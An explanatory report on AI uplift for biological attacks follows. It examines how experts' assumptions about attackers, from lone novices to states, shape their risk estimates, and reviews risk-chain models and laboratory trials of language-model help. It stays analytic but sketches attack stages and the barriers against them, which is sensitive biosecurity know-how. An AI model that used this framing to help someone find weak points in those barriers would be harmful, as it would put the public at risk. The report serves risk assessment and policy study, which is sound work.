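# How assumptions about the attacker shape expert judgments of AI uplift

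## What "uplift" means and which attackers experts have in mind

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, plan projects and write computer code. The same abilities could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers call that help "uplift", and since about 2023 AI companies, governments and independent laboratories have tried to measure it. Experts still disagree about how much danger the same measurements indicate. They disagree partly about AI and partly because they have different attackers in mind, such as a lone amateur or a government laboratory, who face different obstacles.

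In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which language models gave novices no significant benefit in laboratory work. The results, released in February 2026, reassured some people but not others. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. They asked again after revealing the trial's result. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

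Others thought the trial had tested the wrong people. They pointed out that past biological attackers often had scientific training, and that results from beginners are a poor guide to how much AI would help someone with that background. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

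The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The forecasters' question covered any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion of damage. A novice's chance of success is only one part of that risk. The result should have changed forecasters' estimates a lot if they thought most of the risk came from novices, but hardly at all if they thought it came from trained scientists or states. The 30 who didn't change their estimates may have doubted the trial, or they may never have thought that novices added much to the risk.

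### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI rather than the tools already available. A chatbot that recites a textbook provides no uplift if the attacker could have found the textbook in a minute. The baseline for comparison is what the same attacker could do without the AI system, usually with the internet alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety policy, whose threshold includes only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The policy's method for measuring uplift is a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not.

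People tend to overlook the phrase "the same attacker" in the definition. A beginner and a virologist with the same search engine start from very different places, so one model gives them different uplifts. The starting point is hard to establish even for a single kind of person. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that analysts need a shared baseline to compare results and often struggle to establish one. Participants at a 2025 roundtable, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises, attributed part of the difficulty to biology, where data are patchy, results vary with the setting, and much depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from a mentor and find hard to write down. "The internet alone" is also a slightly artificial condition now that ordinary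 search engines return AI-written answers.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four usages. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic applies it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. A trial with student volunteers measures uplift directly under RAND's definition, but under AISI's it does so only if the students resemble the attackers, and someone has to argue that they do.

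### Relative and absolute gain

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and an expert's from 50% to 60%. The novice becomes ten times as likely to succeed, and the expert only 1.2 times as likely. But if each group makes 10,000 attempts, AI adds nine successes for the novices (from one to ten) and 1,000 for the experts (from 5,000 to 6,000).

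The first comparison gives the relative gain. If *p*₀ is the chance of success without AI and *p*₁ the chance with it, the relative gain is *p*₁ / *p*₀. The second leads to the absolute gain, which is the expected harm that AI adds:

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attempts and *D* is the harm from each success. The formula holds both fixed, so it omits the further harm caused if an AI system leads more people to try or makes each attack worse. If every success causes equal harm, the two absolute gains would be equal at about 111 novice attempts per expert attempt. No test of a model can show whether attackers exist in that ratio.

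Ranking attackers by relative gain also usually puts the weakest first, because the gain can never exceed 1 / *p*₀. An expert who starts at 50% can at most double their chance of success, while the novice in the example has room for a ten-thousandfold rise. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a version of this argument as one reason to study lone attackers, who are among the least able to succeed today and so leave AI more room to make a difference. But AI will not necessarily improve their chances.

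Both measures are in use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability of a successful attack with AI by the probability without it, separately for different attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds up harm in dollars. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it attributes $49.65 billion of the added harm to high-volume attacks by the two lowest tiers of attacker and $18 billion to elite intrusions. The paper assumes that such a model does little for state-level operations, so its low figure for states is not evidence that they gain little.

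The same result can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions rose from about 5% to over 17% when they had language models. The reported multiple is 4.16, which is apparently a ratio of odds; the ratio of the two accuracies is nearer 3.4. In absolute terms, the novices gained about 12 percentage points and still got most of the questions wrong. All of these figures measure performance on questions, so estimating an attacker's chance of success from them requires a further argument about what else the attacker has to do.

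### Five levels of attacker, and the insider

That further argument needs a threat model, which describes who attacks, with what means, by what route and to what end. Righetti, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, sorts biological threat models by attacker, type of agent, how the agent is acquired and route to harm. The scheme has five levels of attacker.

| Level | Team | Training and facilities | Budget |
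|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people | No more than an undergraduate degree; basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people | PhDs in a relevant field; potential access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of specialists | Relevant PhDs; moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million |
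| Moderately capable group | More than tens of specialists | Relevant PhDs; purpose-built facilities, plausibly with state affiliation | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team | Drawn from industry and academia; state-of-the-art facilities, likely with state affiliation | From over $100 million to $10 billion |

The first two levels differ only in training and access. Righetti treats both as "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who act without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. The non-expert level is slightly broader than the usual idea of a novice, someone with at most a basic technical education and no practical experience in the field. For example, it includes a biology graduate who has spent a year working in a laboratory.

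Lower on the scale, budgets overlap, so a budget alone does not distinguish a cult from a government. Righetti collects historical figures that show this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Estimates for the state biological programmes of South Africa and Iraq are $30 million and $80 million. The Soviet Union spent about $35 billion, which is above the top of the scale.

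The table has no row for the insider, a skilled individual whose job already gives access to dangerous materials, facilities or systems. Righetti's own examples of lone wolves include Bruce Ivins, the US Army biodefence researcher whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. His training and team size put him in the second row with any other biologist who has a doctorate, but he already worked with anthrax, which the others would have to obtain. Zhang describes RAND's five tiers of attacker for the theft of AI models, which place insiders in the middle tier with cybercrime syndicates. Insiders rank considerably higher when attackers are sorted by what they can reach rather than by their resources.

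Company testing mostly focuses on the top row. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), AI developers' safety policies largely require participants in uplift studies to be non-experts. This requirement, set before any data is collected, excludes the attackers whom most of Transformer's interviewees feared.

### Language models and biological design tools

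Experts who picture strong attackers often have biological design tools in mind rather than general language models. A general language model can discuss nearly any subject in ordinary language. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict the structure of a protein, propose new proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Before 2020, working out a single protein structure could take months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. These tools are much harder to use than a chatbot. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and soon could not follow the output.

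Experts often focus on different attackers. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, several participants stressed that language models can lower barriers for a wide range of users, while others concentrated on design tools, which may extend what sophisticated attackers can do. Righetti similarly distinguishes between spreading known skills to more people and increasing what the most skilled can achieve. Because the GovAI estimate deals mainly with the first, Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

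When the AI tool isn't named, one expert can seem to hold two different opinions. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts from about 2023, one expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" and saw no threat in it. The same expert said that AlphaFold and other design tools had changed their priorities, because the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders would eventually become inadequate. Another interviewee said that language models would help lone actors and terrorist groups, while bioengineering tools would help advanced weapons programmes, mostly those run by states.

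The type of tool is an imperfect guide to the attacker's skill. Transformer reports that in exercises Google and Anthropic ran on their models, language models generally sped up the work of experts and tended to confuse novices, so the general-purpose tool may help the trained user more. The two kinds of tool are also converging. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to put biological questions to AI agents that will run the specialised software and explain the results in plain language. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding agents can recreate such software from limited published information. As agents get better at this, an expert's reference to design tools will become a less reliable sign that they have strong attackers in mind.

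### How the attacker could decide the verdict

An attack is a chain of steps, and the bottleneck is the step at which a given attacker is most likely to fail. It may lie in knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, organisation or intent. Suppose an attack has only two steps, knowing what to do and doing it. A well-read amateur has a 90% chance of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing the second. For a laboratory technician from an unrelated field, the chances are 10% and 90%. Each therefore has a 9% chance of succeeding overall. If an AI system supplied both attackers with perfect knowledge but didn't improve their hands-on skill, the amateur's chance of success would rise to 10% and the technician's to 90%.

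A trial on such amateurs would find almost no uplift, while a trial on such technicians would find enormous uplift, and both results would be accurate. The thesis to test against the evidence is that the attacker determines the bottleneck, which in turn determines how much uplift experts judge AI to provide. If this is right, much of the disagreement should disappear once experts specify which attacker they mean. If experts who specify the same attacker still disagree as much as everyone else, the thesis is wrong, or at least unimportant.

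It probably holds only in part. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed denied that any single technical step blocks every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers in a row, and removing two of them can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. It is also not always clear which step stops people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year and sees almost no attacks, which suggests that few people with the skill want to carry one out.

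Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the same untrained attacker in mind. After the results of the 2025 trial came out, some commentators argued that novices had failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, and others that the mid-2025 models were too weak to help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a defence. The two sides disagree about what a novice can learn, and how fast, from a model that gives good advice, and it will take new experiments with better models to find out.

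## Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Novices could be dangerous as a group even if nearly all of them failed, because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one also has the intent is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. In general, when *n* people have the ability and a fraction *q* of people have the intent, the chance that someone has both is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

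The historical record seems to count against this worry. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, the blogger jefftk expects the future to be different because technology keeps reducing the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources that a catastrophic attack requires. He includes motivation because people who would never spend ten years on a project might spend a month on it. Making attacks easier would therefore give more people the ability to carry one out, and could also raise *q*, the share who are willing to try.

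The calculation treats each attacker as either able or unable to succeed. But most of the people AI might help would still have only a small chance of success, and if that chance is small enough, even a very large number of attackers can produce few successes. Whether the chance is that small depends largely on how many things an attacker has to get right.

### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* to find out whether the greater biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or from the handful with a lot of power.

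In the model, a biological event happens only if someone completes all *N* steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the chain as an intention that becomes an idea, then biological data, then a living organism, which the person grows, tests and disperses. The intention may be "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious", so the chain covers reckless people as well as deliberate attackers.

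People in the model differ in "power", a single number that stands for everything that helps them succeed. Power follows a power law, a distribution in which small values are very common and large ones very rare. If the exponent is 2, people with twice the power are a quarter as common. An S-shaped curve called a sigmoid relates a person's power to their chance of passing each step. A little more power makes a large difference in the middle of the curve, but very little near the bottom, where people almost always fail, or near the top, where they almost always succeed.

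A common choice for a curve of this shape is the logistic function. With it, the number of people at power *x*, and their chance of passing one step, are:

*f*(*x*) ∝ *x*⁻ᵅ

*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *α* sets how quickly people become rarer as power rises, *x*₀ is the power that gives an even chance of passing a step, and *k* sets how steeply the curve climbs. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them is *s*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Multiplying that by the number of people at each level of power gives the level's share of the expected events:

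*g*(*x*) ∝ *x*⁻ᵅ × *s*(*x*)ᴺ

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be highly powered, even though people with little power are far more numerous. The reason is the exponent *N*, the number of steps the perpetrator must pass. Someone who is half as likely as another person to pass each step is a quarter as likely to pass two steps and about a thousandth as likely to pass ten. The formula also implies that the most likely perpetrator need not be the most powerful person in the world. Once people can pass nearly every step, more power barely improves their chances, but people with more power are still rarer.

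As the chain of steps gets shorter, the balance shifts quickly, and weak attackers can become a more likely source of an event than strong ones. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit who gets through, which is why perfect knowledge would do so little for a well-read amateur who lacks hands-on skill.

### A worked example

A simplified, hypothetical example shows how sharp the change can be. A million weak attackers each have a 0.1 probability of passing any given step, and a hundred strong attackers each have a 0.9 probability. The expected number of successes in each group is its size times the probability that one member passes every step.

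| Steps | Successes by a million weak attackers | Successes by a hundred strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |

There are 10,000 weak attackers for each strong one, but a strong attacker is nine times as likely to pass each step. Most successes therefore come from the weak group when the chain has four steps, and from the strong group when it has five. The two groups would have equal numbers of successes at ln 10,000 / ln 9, or about 4.2 steps, where the strong group's advantage at each step, compounded over the chain, equals the weak group's advantage in numbers.

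Suppose the chain has five steps and an AI system raises the weak group's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 on one of them. Expected successes in that group rise from 10 to 50, close to the strong group's 59. If the system does the same for two steps, they rise to 250. The strong group has only a hundred members, so even perfect help at every step would add only 41 successes.

Two experts could agree about everything the AI system does in this example and still disagree about which group of attackers is the greater threat. One might count four difficult steps and the other six. They might also disagree about how weak the weak attackers are, which matters even more. If the weak group's chance at each of the five steps is 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected successes without AI fall from 10 to about 0.3, and if the chance is 0.2, they rise to 320. Doubling the weak attackers' chance at every step multiplies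 their successes by 32, while doubling their number only doubles them. Counting potential attackers is therefore of limited use without a fairly good idea of how often they fail.

The same arithmetic applies to defence. *Defense in Depth* (2019), which models layered security in organisations, contrasts companies that face many low-skill attacks with militaries that face a few highly skilled ones. The number of layers an organisation needs grows with the number of attackers, but at a slowing rate. With the probabilities used above, six independent layers would cut the expected successes of a million weak attackers to one, while it would take 44 layers to do the same for a hundred strong attackers. An extra barrier of ordinary difficulty stops many amateurs but very few capable organisations, so experts who picture different attackers will also value the same safeguard differently.

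### When the steps depend on one another

Such models multiply the chances of passing separate steps, and success at one step is often correlated with success at the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains that the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. It is exact if each probability is the chance of passing that step *given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones*. Errors arise when an analyst measures each step separately, on everyone, and multiplies the averages.

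Multiplying average success rates can greatly underestimate the expected number of successes. Suppose that half of the million members of the weak group in the example have no chance at any step and the other half have a 0.2 chance at each. The average across the whole group is still 0.1 at every step, and multiplying the averages over five steps still gives 10 successes. The true expectation is 160, because only members of the more capable half get past the first step, and they have a 0.2 chance at each later one. A trial that reports the average performance of novices at each task can therefore lead readers to underestimate the risk, which may come mainly from a minority who are good at several tasks.

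A simple chain can also understate the risk because it leaves out other routes an attacker may try after failing at a step. If a weak attacker has two independent routes through one step, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance of passing it is 0.19, which nearly doubles the group's expected successes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore treats a product of step probabilities with only one route per step as a lower bound wherever attackers can substitute one route for another.

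Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied a risk chain to data from an OpenAI study in which 50 people had a chatbot and the internet, and another 50 had only the internet. The participants wrote answers to five tasks, each roughly matching a step in the chain, and biosecurity experts marked the answers' accuracy out of ten. Walsh used the marks as stand-ins for the chance of success at each step, multiplied them in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed that every successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

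Those tolls correspond to an overall chance of success of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, a 3.4-fold increase. A rise from about 35% to 44% at every step would produce this increase. Yet according to Walsh, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Multiplying the chances of success across the steps can turn gains too small for a trial to distinguish from chance into a large gain, and it can magnify small errors in the same way. The chatbot is long out of date, and Walsh presents the calculation as a demonstration of the method. A score for a written plan is also a poor estimate of the chance of carrying it out.

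### Power, intent and deterrence

A single scale of power is a convenient simplification, since attackers can be strong in one respect and weak in another. It also makes the effect of AI hard to represent. A language model can give someone expert advice but not a laboratory or colleagues, so it raises their chances at some steps but not others. The two-group example, in which attackers get help at one or two steps, is therefore closer to the real situation than a general increase in power.

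A bigger problem is that the chain begins with an intention, but people in the model differ only in power, and powerful people are not necessarily more willing to attack. A government has territory and leaders that its enemies can strike in return, and it may have other weapons that suit its aims better. A lone attacker may not expect to survive, and so may be less deterred by retaliation. In the five-step example, if deterrence led nine in ten of the strong attackers to hold back, their expected successes would fall from 59 to about six, fewer than the weak group's ten.

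Most of the weak group may also drop out once we count only people who would try an attack. If a million people have some small ability to carry one out, but only one in 10,000 of them would try, there are 100 weak attackers, with 0.001 expected successes at five steps. The rarity of attacks by trained biologists suggests that the willing share is very small. Any estimate of the risk from lone attackers, including Righetti's, depends on how many such people the analyst counts.

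One remedy is to estimate willingness separately. *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point*, which models cyberattacks, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. This separates the effect of AI drawing new people into crime from the effect of AI letting existing criminals try more often. The chance of success and the harm from each success are also estimated separately.

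An estimate of harm needs an assumption about the attacker because the most likely perpetrator may not do the most damage. The risk chain model gives the likely source of an event, regardless of the event's size. With four steps, the weak group in the example has 100 expected successes and the strong group has about 66, but if a strong attacker's success did ten times as much damage as a weak attacker's, the strong group would cause most of the harm. Walsh adds that the chance of success and the harm affect each other. A more ambitious plan is harder to complete and does more damage if it works, although a severe outbreak may also provoke a stronger public health response.

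### Montague's objection

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thinks the number of weak attackers hardly matters, because testing how an agent spreads is so much harder than the other steps. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, considers only newly engineered agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an agent has to spread by itself, and Montague argues that how it would spread depends mostly on the world around it and very little on its own design. Developers therefore cannot predict the spread from the design and have to test the agent, then test again after each change, which takes money, facilities and an organisation that lasts. Montague says this step is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier ones.

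Montague argues that an attacker must intend harm and have large resources. This rules out lone attackers and very small groups, which lack the resources, and accidents, because nobody goes through many rounds of development by mistake. States have the resources, but Montague thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves medium-sized, ideologically driven organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo. Montague thinks AI changes little because attackers would still need real-world data that nobody has collected, and no amount of intelligence can replace it.

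Montague gives no measurements to support the difficulty figures, which range from 10,000 to ten million. As a rough illustration, suppose the weak attackers' chance at the hard step is 10,000 times smaller than 0.1, or one in 100,000. If AI made every other step certain, a million weak attackers would still succeed ten times on average. If the chance were ten million times smaller, the average would be 0.01 successes. The upper figure would therefore make the weak group nearly irrelevant, while the lower one would leave a serious danger if AI removed the other obstacles and a million people tried.

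The objection also applies only to attackers who develop a new agent, since someone who used an existing one would avoid the step. Montague replies that an attack with an existing agent would do less harm because doctors and governments would already know what they were facing. That might reassure someone worried about the collapse of civilisation, but not someone worried about an attack that kills thousands. Other experts think the hardest step comes much earlier, in hands-on laboratory work, where the evidence about AI is quite different.

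Montague presents the argument as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, and credits them with the view that weak attackers, each a very small threat, together make up "the bulk of the danger". The main result in their abstract is nearly the opposite, that the likely perpetrator is highly powered. The most plausible explanation is that Montague was describing what happens when the chain gets shorter. When describing their paper, Montague stresses that biotechnology has made the early steps much easier, and the abstract says that weak people can quickly overtake strong ones when there are fewer steps. In the two-group example, Montague's summary would be right at four steps and wrong at five. A misreading is less likely because Montague thanks both Sandberg and Nelson for criticising versions of the theory, though that doesn't mean they approved the summary.

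The abstract is the better guide to the model's general result, and it changes what the objection shows. A single very hard step supports the conclusion that the perpetrator would be powerful, but it undermines the fear that progress on the other steps will shift the danger to weak attackers. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a later article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Nelson and Hersman welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but object that the field focuses too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups.

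### An estimate of who poses the risk

A 2026 forum essay on catastrophic biological risk attributes about 80% of the risk to non-state attackers (range 65–95%), 15% to states (5–25%) and 5% to accidents by civilian scientists (1–10%). The figures cover catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity and exclude AI systems that attack on their own initiative. The author says the estimates are based on intuition and rules of thumb.

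Assumptions about intent explain much of the breakdown. The author thinks well-meaning scientists are unlikely to produce something so destructive by accident. States have mostly preferred weapons that do not spread from person to person, and even a government that developed a catastrophic weapon would probably not use it on purpose. More than 80% of the state share therefore comes from accidental or unauthorised release. Non-state attackers get the largest share because the author believes that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology, and that AI could make it much easier to obtain. On this view, past attacks were few and weak mainly because the attackers lacked the technology. If attacks were few mainly because hardly anyone wanted to carry them out, the non-state share would be much too high.

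The 80% figure covers all non-state attackers, not just weak ones. They range from a lone beginner to an organisation with tens of millions of dollars, which are far apart on Sandberg and Nelson's scale of power. Montague also expects the danger to come from non-state attackers, and could accept a high non-state share while dismissing lone attackers. The forum essay's author is more worried about people with relatively few resources, and so prioritises measures that keep dangerous capabilities out of their reach, including checks on DNA orders. Montague expects those checks to achieve little, because any organisation able to complete the hardest step could get around them. He would rather have intelligence agencies look for large development programmes.

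## The lone novice and the question of hands-on skill

The lone novice has fewer resources than any other attacker, with no relevant training, little money and nobody to ask. People who assess this attacker usually assume the novice wants to do harm, and the laboratory trials run so far also supplied the equipment and materials. The remaining bottleneck is expertise, since the novice has to learn what to do and then manage to do it by hand.

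Novices prompt both the strongest alarm about AI and the strongest doubt. The alarm arises because language models appear to offer the expertise that novices lack, and novices greatly outnumber virologists. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote in 2026 that a language model can sometimes compress years of biology study into hours. Sceptics emphasise the novice's lack of laboratory experience. A chatbot can describe a technique but cannot practise it for the user, so they expect it to help a trained scientist sooner than a beginner.

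Early studies could not settle the question of hands-on skill because they tested only plans. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers and plan an operation, some with a language model and some without. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were, but the models used are long obsolete.

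### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial to put novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

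Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the machines, and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

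| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

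Hong and colleagues chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four with it. If the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better in other respects. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step in assembling DNA. But these 21 results aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so a few more people starting a task well can put their group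 ahead at every step that follows.

To get more out of sparse data, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but it is quite possible that AI doesn't help, and a fourfold benefit is very unlikely. This analysis deserves somewhat less weight because they chose it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

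### What the result rules out

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the results were in, and almost everyone expected more participants to succeed than did. The median forecaster thought 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The forecasters were plainly wrong about how many novices would succeed. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate for the AI group probably lies between about 2% and 13%, well short of 27%. The trial is much less decisive about the relative gain. A rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which falls inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists, who did so badly on the success rates, had in effect predicted a ratio of only 1.33, close to the pooled estimate. (These are ratios of median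 forecasts, and an individual forecaster may have expected something different.)

So few participants finished that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Active Site acknowledges in its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

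Ability as well as luck may explain why nine people finished. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, 12 assembled the DNA, and four did both. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If success at one task had no bearing on success at the other, about two people in each group would have done both. The counts are small, but they fit the earlier warning about averages, since a few able novices may account for most of the complete successes. Scores on a reasoning test predicted who would succeed at growing cells, but prior biology experience did not.

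Hong and colleagues looked for signs that AI helped some kinds of participant more than others and found none. They could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

### Answering questions and doing the work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-based study released in the same month, seems at first to contradict this finding. Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and found that language models more than tripled novices' accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI. Expert virologists scored 22% with the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which the study had expert scores.

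Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer coding or design task. Even so, the gains are much too large to dismiss, and they appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

The eighth was a long design exercise in virology, and the organisers gave every participant the published paper describing the method. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference well within chance. The researchers suspect that the paper already provided the knowledge AI would otherwise have found, although they also report that an instruction was missing and that the models sometimes refused to help on this exercise. If they are right, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding and supplying information.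 Participants in the Active Site trial could look up methods and watch demonstrations whether or not they had AI, which would have narrowed AI's advantage.

A model's test score also overstates what a novice gets from using the model. On one set of questions about biology research, the best model alone scored about 61%, while novices using models scored 42%. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. But experts write those questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

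Small errors also accumulate in laboratory work, unlike on a test. Suppose a task involves 20 decisions and a model gives the right advice on each one 90% of the time. On a test, that model scores 90%. A novice who follows all its advice without noticing any mistakes completes the whole task about 12% of the time. Improving the advice to 99% would raise that to about 82%, so a small gain on a test can make a large difference in the laboratory. The example assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that the novice gets one try. Real tasks allow for some mistakes, and participants in the trial could start again.

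Some of what novices lacked was also hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Professional scientists seem to meet the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

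*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, treats them as complementary and argues that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That reading fits the studies' results, but it assumes that participants in the laboratory failed mainly for physical reasons, and later analysis put that assumption in doubt.

### The Los Alamos pilot

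The results of a much smaller laboratory trial leaned the other way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab three days to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three participants with AI and two without.

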